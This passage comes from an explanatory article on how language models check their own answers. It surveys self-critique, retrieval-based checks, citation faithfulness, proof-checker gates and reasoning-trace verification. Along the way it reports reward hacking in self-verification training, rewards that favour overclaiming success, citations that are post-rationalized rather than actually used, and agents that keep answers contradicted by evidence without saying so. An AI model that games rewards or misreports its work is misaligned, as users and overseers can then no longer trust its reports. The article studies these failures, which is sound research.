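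The variants of the method differ mainly in what text is in the model's context while it answers the questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass, directly below the draft. The two-step version puts the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the model can't copy from the draft or from its other answers. Factor-and-revise adds another prompt for each question, in which the model checks whether the new answer conflicts with the draft.

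Hiding the draft matters because a language model continues whatever text it is given. If the draft lists Clinton among people born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. If it repeats the mistake because of the draft, the draft passes the check regardless of where she was born.

The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The table gives the share of correct names in answers to two kinds of list question, and the share of facts in biographies that an automatic fact-checker found to be supported.

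| | People by profession and birthplace | Wikipedia categories (harder) | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 56% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 61% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 64% |
| Factor-and-revise | not tested | not tested | 71% |

The most informative comparison is between the joint and two-step versions. Both produce verification questions, answers and a revision, so they use similar amounts of computation. But only the two-step version hides the draft while the model answers the questions. Its higher scores suggest that the answers affected the result, and that they were more useful when the model couldn't copy them from the draft.

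The biographies also became more accurate without losing much true content. Drafts averaged 16.6 facts, roughly 9 supported and 7 unsupported. After factor-and-revise, they averaged 12.3, roughly 9 supported and 3 or 4 unsupported. Shortening the text wouldn't produce this gain by itself. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut another model's biographies to ten sentences, the share of supported facts rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%. The birthplace lists lost more of their true content, since the two-step version removed 36% of the right names along with 77% of the wrong ones.

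Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test whether sampling several drafts with the same computation, and keeping the names that recurred, would have done as well. They did try asking for step-by-step reasoning, which lowered the share of right names on the birthplace lists from 12% to 8%, but on a different model, Llama 2 70B Chat. So there is some evidence against extra computation as the explanation for the improvement, but none against extra sampling.

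Llama got only about 17% of the names in its birthplace lists right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is easier than "Which politicians were born in New York?", so the check had better information than the draft. A check on a birthday has no such advantage, because the obvious way to verify "3 July" is to ask when Adam Kalai was born, which is the original question. For single facts like this, chain-of-verification becomes the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026. The check could instead use a yes-or-no question, such as "Was Kalai born on 3 July?", but these worked less well in the factored version (19% of names right on the harder lists, against 22% with open questions). In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the suggested fact whether or not it was true.

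There are few factual tests of the method on the leading models of 2026, but it can help a much stronger model than Llama 65B, as the previous section's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models but measured creativity. Most of the models used more unusual programming techniques and wrote more varied stories, while the share of programs that were correct and met the constraints hardly changed. Verification questions can evidently change a model's output for reasons unrelated to finding errors.

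### Draft, criticise, revise

In self-critique, the model drafts an answer, looks for problems in it, and answers again in light of its criticism, with a new prompt for each step but no separate questions. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested this on school mathematics and multiple-choice common-sense questions. After one round, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% in mathematics and from 82.0% to 79.5% on common sense. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed in mathematics but fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on common sense. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards one of them.

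Some of the losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answered only 200 questions per test, and with one prompt GPT-4 Turbo's mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. But none of the models improved on either test with any of the prompts Huang and colleagues tried.

Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong drafts. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. This is a poor measure of self-correction, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where a model that revises only wrong answers can raise its score just by picking another option.

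In another case, the gain came from an instruction that was clear only in the second prompt. In a study of a method called Self-Refine, the first prompt gave models 20 to 30 concepts to use in a text but didn't clearly require all of them. The feedback prompt then asked which concepts were missing. With these prompts, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues added to the first prompt that the paragraph must include all the concepts, the first draft covered 81.8%, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

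They tested the role of sampling in debate, a related method in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the mathematics problems with one answer and 83.0% with a debate that used nine answers. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. The debate improved on a single answer, but the discussion added no accuracy beyond what a vote could provide with less computation.

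### What the criticism contributes

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) separated judging that a draft is wrong from explaining what is wrong with it. They gave GPT-4 four kinds of puzzle that a simple program can mark without error. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the familiar words disguised.

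In one arrangement, GPT-4 judged and criticised its own solutions for up to 15 rounds. In others, the marking program decided when to stop, and GPT-4 received a description of its first error, a message that it was wrong with no details, or only the original prompt again. The table shows how many of 100 puzzles it solved.

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
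| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges and criticises | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Program judges, describes first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program judges, reports only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program judges, no feedback, 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Program judges, no feedback, 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Outside Blocksworld, the content of the criticism made little difference once the program decided when to stop. GPT-4 did about as well with no feedback, given enough attempts. The rise in graph colouring from 16 to 37 therefore came from repeated guessing and reliable checking rather than the detailed feedback.

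When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, it rejected 93.5% of the incorrect ones and 95.8% of the correct ones, so its check wasn't truth-sensitive at all by the definition used here. Someone who saw only the first figure would have thought GPT-4 was excellent at detecting errors.

Self-critique worked better in Blocksworld than Stechly and colleagues' general conclusion suggests. GPT-4 rejected 81% of the incorrect plans and only 15% of the correct ones, and its own criticism raised the number of puzzles solved from 40 to 55. Voting among 15 answers solved only 42, so sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. GPT-4 also did better here when the program described the error, solving 87 puzzles compared with 60 when the program reported only that the plan was wrong. That fits an earlier finding by Tyen and colleagues, cited in *AhaPro* (2026), that telling a model where its error is can help the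 model correct it.

### Better results from newer models

Some models newer than GPT-4 can correct their own answers without tools or outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models under these conditions. The largest gains came on logical formulas, where the task is to make every clause true by choosing which variables are true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires substituting the chosen values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

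Mistral Large solved 34.6% of the formulas at first. Its second pass solved another 32.5% and made only 2.1% wrong that had been right. A working check would produce this result, though a fresh attempt might also succeed again on the easiest formulas. Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with several independent attempts, so they can't say how much of the gain those attempts would have achieved.

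Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy also rose on expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, from 11% to 13.5%, but the change wasn't statistically significant and the pattern behind it was very different. The model abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers and corrected a slightly larger number of wrong ones, which looks more like guessing again than checking. In a word game, the same model changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. If a model nearly always revises, its revisions carry almost no information about which drafts needed revising.

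A cleaner way to separate the effect of checking from that of sampling is to generate one set of answers and compare two ways of choosing among them. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with six small models that answer questions about geometric diagrams. Each model produced four answers per question, and the final answer was either the most common one or the one the model judged best. Voting was more accurate for four of the six models, and self-judgement was ahead by less than half a percentage point for the other two. The worst case for self-judgement was VLAA-Thinker-3B, which got 44.2% right with a single answer, 46.4% by voting and 27.5% by self-judgement.

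*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that, in small models, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy past a certain point. This doesn't prove that the extra length causes the errors, since harder problems may lead to longer corrections.

### When a model can recognise its own error

Checking should be easier than answering, even for plain facts. To name the capital of France, a model has to pick the right word from its whole vocabulary, but to judge "Paris" it only has to choose between yes and no. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models could generally recognise a fact before they could state it. They also retained the ability to recognise facts better than the ability to state them when the researchers then trained them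 on unrelated material.

Large commercial models showed a similar gap. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If those rates held for its own drafts and it withheld every answer it rejected, 87% of the remaining answers would be correct. Raising reasoning effort didn't close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

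The rates probably don't hold for a model's own drafts, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores. A model's own mistake is an answer it was likely to give, so it should be harder for the model to reject. Davidson and colleagues found a related effect with pop charts, where models readily rejected a random top-ten song as that week's number three, for example, but were less likely to reject the song that had held the position a week earlier. A check also can't use a fact that the model never learned, and models often could neither give nor recognise winning lottery numbers, which few texts mention.

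In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. He planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. A model might correct a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but let the same statement stand in its own answer. Tsui defines a model's "blind spot" as the proportional drop in its correction rate when the error is in its own reply. If a model corrected 80% of errors from the user and 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot would be 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

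Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data in which speakers rarely correct themselves. Training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced it by 76%, so training can fix much of the failure. But tests with planted errors understate the problem. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so attributing the mistakes to someone else rarely helped. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have failed for some other reason.

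A model can still detect that it doesn't know the right answer. Comparing several of its answers to the same question works because guesses vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. It fails when the model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it every time. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the comparison missed the wrong answers that both attempts agreed on. Withholding answers when samples disagree also causes unnecessary refusals, particularly in small models, according to *Do I Really Know?* (2026).

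A model that checks its own draft has the same gaps in its knowledge both times, but it doesn't always make the same mistakes. Repeating a question exposes unstable guesses, and asking an easier question can bring out knowledge that the draft didn't use, but neither method helps much with a stable false belief.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Developers can also train a model to judge its own work. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey, lists large-scale fine-tuning among the conditions under which self-correction works. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs and then assess them. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

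That verifier is also a language model. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier earned reward for predicting their scores. The verifier could therefore earn reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to assess whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. After they added the meta-verifier's feedback to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.

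The proof-writing model then has to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it. If both are in the required format, its reward is

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*,

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is the quality of its written assessment.

Suppose the proof is worthless, so *s* = 0. If the model claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. If it admits the failure and explains it well, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof earns 1 if the model recognises it as perfect and at most 0.76 if the model calls it worthless. Falsely claiming success therefore lowers the model's reward, but a good proof earns far more than an honest, well-explained admission of failure.

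However, the reward favors claiming success even when the model isn't very confident. Suppose a model thinks its proof has probability *p* of scoring 1 and will otherwise score 0. Leaving aside the quality of the written assessment, claiming success adds 0.24*p* to its expected reward, and admitting failure adds 0.24(1 − *p*). Claiming success has the higher expected reward whenever *p* exceeds 50%. A model that is 60% sure should therefore give itself full marks, so those marks don't guarantee that the proof is correct.

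A different reward could train the model to report its uncertainty. *SVR* (2026) has the model state a confidence along with its verdict, and includes a reward based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). If the outcome is 1 with probability *p* and the model states confidence *c*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*². This is smallest when *c* = *p*, so a model that is 60% sure does best by reporting 60%.

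Mathematicians gave DeepSeekMath-V2's best proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90. For each competition problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the most promising proofs. Voting can't replace the judge here, because two valid proofs may have little in common. In a separate test, the model made 32 attempts at each problem, and the proofs it marked highest were much better than average. Its self-assessments were therefore informative about quality, although the verifier supplied the final scores in that test. Shao and colleagues also found that repeated revision improved the proofs, but they didn't compare it with making the same number of fresh attempts and keeping the best.

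The verifier and the proof-writer may share blind spots, because Shao and colleagues built the proof-writer from a copy of the verifier. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' scores. The system analysed each new proof many times and labelled it correct if no analysis found a confirmed fault. A proof with a flaw that every analysis missed would therefore enter the training data labelled correct. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgement, and the Putnam result suggests that missed flaws were uncommon on problems of that kind. But Friedl and colleagues' worry still applies, since the model learns to predict what its verifier would accept.

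Rewarding a model for appearing to check its work is riskier. *PAPO* (2026) describes training that scores a model's working as well as its final answer, and compares the resulting model with one rewarded only for its answers. On olympiad problems that both solved, the first model included an explicit verification step 47.7% of the time and the second 22.7%. For instance, after finding that *x* = 9, the first model substituted 9 back into the equation. This is a sound way to check, but because both models solved these problems, the comparison gives no evidence that the extra checks corrected anything. Solutions with a check scored higher, which is enough to explain why the model wrote more checks.

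The safest reward compares the model's verdict with a known correct answer, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) does. Without such an answer, developers sometimes treat the model's most common answer as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of these methods, describes a run in which the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, the model's accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4% as it learned to give answers that matched each other, whether or not they were correct. When researchers accepted the most common answer only if it also passed the proof checker Lean, training worked about as well as with known correct answers.

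## Checks against outside sources and tools

A model that never learned Adam Kalai's birthday can't find the right date by checking its own answer. A web page or a register can supply the date, so checking against an outside source can correct errors that self-critique can at best flag. This works only if the source affects the answer, and a citation is poor evidence that it did.

### Searching after the draft

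*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early design for such a check, which starts from a finished draft. In one example, the draft contains the claim that a sleeper's breathing switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. A language model turns the draft into questions, such as how often the nostrils switch. The system searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant snippet of about four sentences. The model then compares the answer implied by the draft with the answer implied by the snippet. Here the snippet gives about two hours, so the model changes only the number in the draft. Finally, the system attaches up to five snippets as evidence for the revised text.

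In retrieval-augmented generation, which Fisher thinks can stop a chatbot from bullshitting, the system searches first, and the model then writes its answer with the retrieved passages in its context. There is no draft to check, and nothing makes the model compare what it writes with the passages. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which such models ignored the documents or even contradicted them. A system that searches after drafting can also look for evidence about the exact claims in the draft.

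RARR edits a draft only when the evidence disagrees with it. If a draft gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July and the search finds a page that doesn't mention the birthday, RARR detects no disagreement and keeps the date. It also discards edits that change more than 50 characters or half of the text, because such edits tend to overwrite the draft, and so a large error can remain even after the check has found it.

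SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, treats missing evidence differently. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), SAFE searches for evidence on each claim in a long answer and classifies the claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. SAFE grades answers and doesn't revise them, but a developer could use its labels to decide which claims to withhold.

### Does the source make the difference?

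In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models write their own search queries, check their drafts against the results and revise them, for up to three rounds. They also ran the procedure with the same prompts but no search, so the model wrote the "evidence" itself. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the source from the effect of the extra prompts and computation. The table gives the share of questions that ChatGPT answered exactly right, in samples of 500 from three tests of general knowledge.

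| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, with written reasoning | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Most common of ten answers | 52.6% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| CRITIC without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| CRITIC with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |

Search accounted for about two thirds of the gain on AmbigNQ and nearly all of it on HotpotQA, where a question requires several facts. On TriviaQA, a vote among ten answers did slightly better without using any outside source. The tool also mattered less in mathematics, where it was a program that ran the model's code. On one set of school problems, CRITIC raised ChatGPT's score from 72.5% to 78.2% with the tool and to 77.0% without it.

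These models date from early 2023. Current search agents mix drafting with checking by searching, reading, forming a guess and searching again over many rounds. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how far such agents depend on what they find. Without tools, six models correctly answered between 20% and 45% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, in at least one of four attempts. When they searched, more than half of their queries built on information that first appeared in their own reasoning. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the models took it up within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

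Searching to confirm a guess isn't a fault in itself, since that is how a check on a draft works. More worryingly, when the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left only irrelevant or misleadingly similar ones, the agents' average score fell to 6%, compared with 26% without any tools. The search clearly influenced their answers, but it led them away from many they could have got right from memory. Some of the fall may reflect caution, because an agent that declined to answer for lack of evidence would also have scored zero.

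### Citations for answers the model already had

Suppose a model has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It answers from memory, then cites a retrieved page that states the same fact. The page supports the claim, but the model would have answered "Berlin" even if the page had named Munich.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, would call this citation correct but not faithful. It is correct because the document supports the statement, but it would be faithful only if the document had also helped to cause the statement. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite.

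In one study, researchers tested Command R+, which its developer trained to answer with citations. After the model had answered a question, they took a few words from a cited statement in the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended them to a different document and asked again. The added words conveyed no fact, so they gave the model no good reason to cite that document. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant to the question but not cited in the first answer, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

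Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. The control makes the 55% figure hard to interpret, because an answer that already cites a document for some other statement will cite it again without any planted words. For relevant documents that the first answer hadn't cited, the planted words caused the model to cite them for 14% of claims on the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used, and for 3% to 15% on three others.

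In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of its answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents were no more faithful overall. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

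Neither experiment shows that the answers came from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then cited the wrong one. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reports something similar inside one small model, where shallow rules for choosing citations ran in parallel with the process that produced the answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answers came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They replaced a value, usually a date, in every passage with a false one and asked the question again. They took the false value as evidence that the model had used the passages, and the original value as evidence that it had relied on memory. In one case, they changed 1977 to 1952 in the passages, but Qwen2.5-7B still dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three of the edited passages.

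Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1% and 16% of the claims came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the share generally rose with size, reaching 13% for its largest model. The share also depended on how implausible the false date was, since rejecting an absurd date shows good judgement. When the false dates were only two to five years off, the largest Qwen model's share fell to about 9%.

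The models mostly followed the passages, even when the passages were wrong. Given passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated that date. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer, reporting both the date in the passages and the one it remembered, and warning that the source might be wrong.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with programs that judge whether a passage supports a claim, but these did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it, so the source passes a support check. That doesn't explain this result, because in the results for Qwen2.5-7B, none of the passages cited for such claims contained the date in the claim. A competent check should have flagged them all, so the experiment shows that these programs are weak. The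 explanation is a good argument about ordinary sources, though, since even a better program couldn't tell whether a model had actually used a source that agreed with it.

### Drafts that survive contrary evidence

A self-verification step is most useful when the source contradicts the draft. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this case in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They collected questions a model had answered wrongly without help, put the wrong answer in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and supplied passages containing the right answer.

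Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss repeated a confidently stated error in at most 3% of cases and gave the right answer in more than 90%. Nemotron 3 Nano did so in 27.5% of cases, and in 49% when the user insisted on the wrong answer. All four models were given the evidence, so providing a source doesn't ensure that a model will use it.

Models did worse when they had to find the evidence themselves. Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, but Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the trials. Even when Nemotron received the decisive passage at the start, it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 trials.

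Stronger models can also keep an answer that the evidence no longer supports. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about biological datasets, then removed the relevant evidence or edited the data to support a different option. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 averaged 95% with the original data and 83% with no data. After the edits, only 61% of runs switched to the newly supported option. In one run, the agent noticed that a gene was missing from the dataset but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

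Zhang and Li therefore propose a stricter score. A correct answer counts only if the agent also changes or qualifies it when the evidence is removed, and switches answers when the evidence is reversed. Under this score, the Claude agents' average fell from 95% to 41%.

The agents could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge apparently overrode the analysis. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. A scientist might also distrust data that contradicted established biology, but would be expected to mention the conflict, and most runs that kept the old answer never did. The question format also contributed, since adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit that agents earned for keeping the old answer after the evidence was removed.

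### What the tool leaves out

A model can report a tool's output accurately and still mislead the user if that output describes the results badly. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its search tools returned at most 20 documents. The archive held 4,772 documents for 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)" and didn't indicate that there were more.

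Jeffries wrote two descriptions of the same search result for each of 40 cases. One left out an important fact that the other included, sometimes with advice on how to treat it. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each case five times with each description, for a total of 1,200 runs. Separately, Jeffries wrote one false answer per case and asked three models to judge whether the tool's output supported it. The table shows how the results changed from the incomplete description to the clear one. The middle column leaves out eight cases that Jeffries used to refine the grading rules.

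| What the incomplete description left out | Answers with unsupported claims | False answers accepted, of 30 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool had searched | 100% → 8% | 30 → 0 |
| How many results there were in total | 62% → 0% | 30 → 0 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 → 0 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% → 94% | 18 → 14 |

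In the first three rows, the description alone reversed all 90 of the verifiers' judgements. Their mistakes were understandable, because they had only the tool's output, which did appear to support the false answers. Jeffries tried two remedies on 46 false answers that agents had actually written. Asking whether an answer was correct, instead of whether the output supported it, left the acceptance rate at 98%. Supplying the missing facts without changing the question lowered the rate from 96% to 61%. When Jeffries did both, the verifiers rejected every answer.

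Jeffries chose cases in which the output was known to mislead, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is. They show that a second model adds little protection if it sees the same incomplete output as the first. Clearer wording isn't always enough either. In the last row, the agents kept presenting document numbers as scan numbers even when the output labelled them, and Jeffries concludes that the software itself has to prevent such mix-ups.

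### Checks that can stop an action

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that agents should look for evidence against an action before taking it. In their example, an agent asked to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended might confirm the total and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. Their method, BlackSwan, applies Karl Popper's idea that a theory gains credibility by surviving attempts to refute it.

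Before taking an action that would change anything, the agent predicts what the action should achieve. It then lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, such as a guest having cancelled. It settles this list before looking for evidence, so it can't limit itself to suspicions it already knows how to dismiss. It tests each suspicion against what it has already seen, or with further steps that change nothing, such as reading messages. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the system withholds the action and the agent drafts another. Otherwise the action goes ahead, even if some suspicions remain unresolved.

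Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan with Qwen3.5-27B on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web applications. On the harder tasks, the model succeeded 58% of the time when it acted immediately and 85% with BlackSwan. A rival method that looks for evidence in favour of an action reached 64% in the same tests, while its developers reported 70%. BlackSwan still reached 82% with the model's extended reasoning switched off, which is some evidence that the improvement doesn't come only from more reasoning.

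Another difference from CRITIC is that BlackSwan blocks the action when a suspicion is confirmed. CRITIC only adds the criticism to the model's prompt, so the model can still repeat its first answer. A model that finds a problem doesn't always act on it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports that the models that inspected safety evidence most often weren't necessarily the ones that halted most often after seeing a problem. A gate, a software rule that releases only what passes a check, stops the action without relying on the model to halt. But BlackSwan's gate is still limited by the model's judgement, because the same model proposes the action, lists the suspicions and decides whether the evidence confirms them.

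### What a proof checker guarantees

In formal mathematics, a program can make that judgement instead. Lean is a language for writing proofs that software can check by confirming that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. In November 2026, Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI had released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The disproof, which passed Lean's check, contradicts the conjecture's claim that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

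Suppose a developer releases only proofs that Lean accepts. No experiment is needed to show that Lean's verdict affects the output, because a rejected proof never reaches the user. This is true whether or not the model's reasoning trace mentions checking, and even if the model would have ignored a warning. Lean also checks the particular proof, and a false formal statement can't pass unless Lean has a bug or the proof relies on a false assumption. Such a system meets every condition for a check that connects a claim to the truth.

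Lean guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved, not that the statement means what the author claims in ordinary language. In the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, "short" means that some polynomial in the polyhedron's dimension and number of flat sides limits the length of the path, so a disproof has to rule out every polynomial. If an author's formal statement ruled out only linear limits, Lean could accept a valid proof of this much weaker result, and the author could still announce that the conjecture was false. A person who understands the mathematics has to compare the formal definitions with the original question.

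Lean also lets authors assume a statement without proving it, so the gate has to reject proofs that depend on unapproved assumptions. The gate doesn't check the text accompanying the proof, such as the model's explanation of why the argument works or how it relates to earlier research.

Most factual claims have no formal proof, but a developer could still check birthdays, for example, by releasing only dates that match an official register. The check would again determine whether the user received an answer, but the answer would be only as reliable as the register and the program that finds the right person's entry in it.

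## Checks written in the reasoning trace

When a model writes "let me double-check" in its reasoning trace, it also writes the check, the verdict and any correction. No separate program like Lean enforces the verdict.

### Why models write "let me check"

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. In a common version, the model writes several traces for the same problem, a program grades the final answers, and training makes the higher-scoring traces more likely. The reward applies to the whole trace. If a model solves an equation, writes "wait, let me double-check", repeats the calculation and gives the same correct answer, training reinforces the remark along with the solution, even though the check didn't change the answer. Training also reinforces remarks that led the model to find and fix a mistake, so the model can learn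 to write them more often from both useful and useless checks.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as scaling up something pretrained models already do occasionally. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that rewarding correct answers encourages a model to stay on topic and avoid blatant falsehoods. This reward gives the model no reason to be brief or to reveal when it has settled on an answer.

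Chance can also partly determine whether a model writes such a remark. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, restarted models from points where the models had reaffirmed earlier work. Some continuations began another check, while others went straight to the result. When Liu and colleagues blocked "wait" wherever a model gave it a low probability, five models wrote 8–19% less with nearly the same accuracy.

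One of their examples, printed in shortened form, asks how many ways there are to shelve three maths books and five English books with each subject kept together. The model multiplies 6 × 6 × 120, gets 4,320 and writes "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is right, but the first 6 should be 2, because the two subjects can be shelved in only two orders. With 6 orders for the maths books and 120 for the English books, the correct answer is 2 × 6 × 120 = 1,440. At most, the remark reports a check of the arithmetic.

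### How often a check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such text changes an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from the fairly easy MATH500 to AIME, a hard American school competition. Another language model read each trace line by line and listed every candidate answer, meaning any line that answered the question or was one trivial step from answering it. This model was instructed not to judge whether the answers were right, and a separate program checked them. Human reviewers accepted about 94% of the 426 extracted answers they examined.

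Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

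A sound check should leave a right answer unchanged, so these figures don't by themselves show that the checks do very little. DeepSeek-R1's first answer was right on 95.2% of the 500 MATH500 problems, so it had only 24 wrong answers to correct. It gave 6.3 candidate answers per trace on average, which makes about 2,700 reflections in all. If it had corrected all 24 errors at the first opportunity, fewer than 1% of its reflections would have been corrective. The confirmatory category also combines checks that pass a right answer with checks that pass a wrong one.

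The share of wrong first answers that the model later corrected is more informative. The table below shows this share, calculated from Kang and colleagues' accuracy scores. Right answers that became wrong have been subtracted, so the models corrected at least the share shown.

| Model | Right, first → final answer (average of five benchmarks) | Wrong first answers recovered, average | AIME 2025 | Olympiad Bench | MATH500 |
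|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% → 90.6% | 14% | 3% | 19% | 67% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% → 85.0% | 17% | 8% | 28% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% → 84.7% | 19% | 9% | 28% | 67% |
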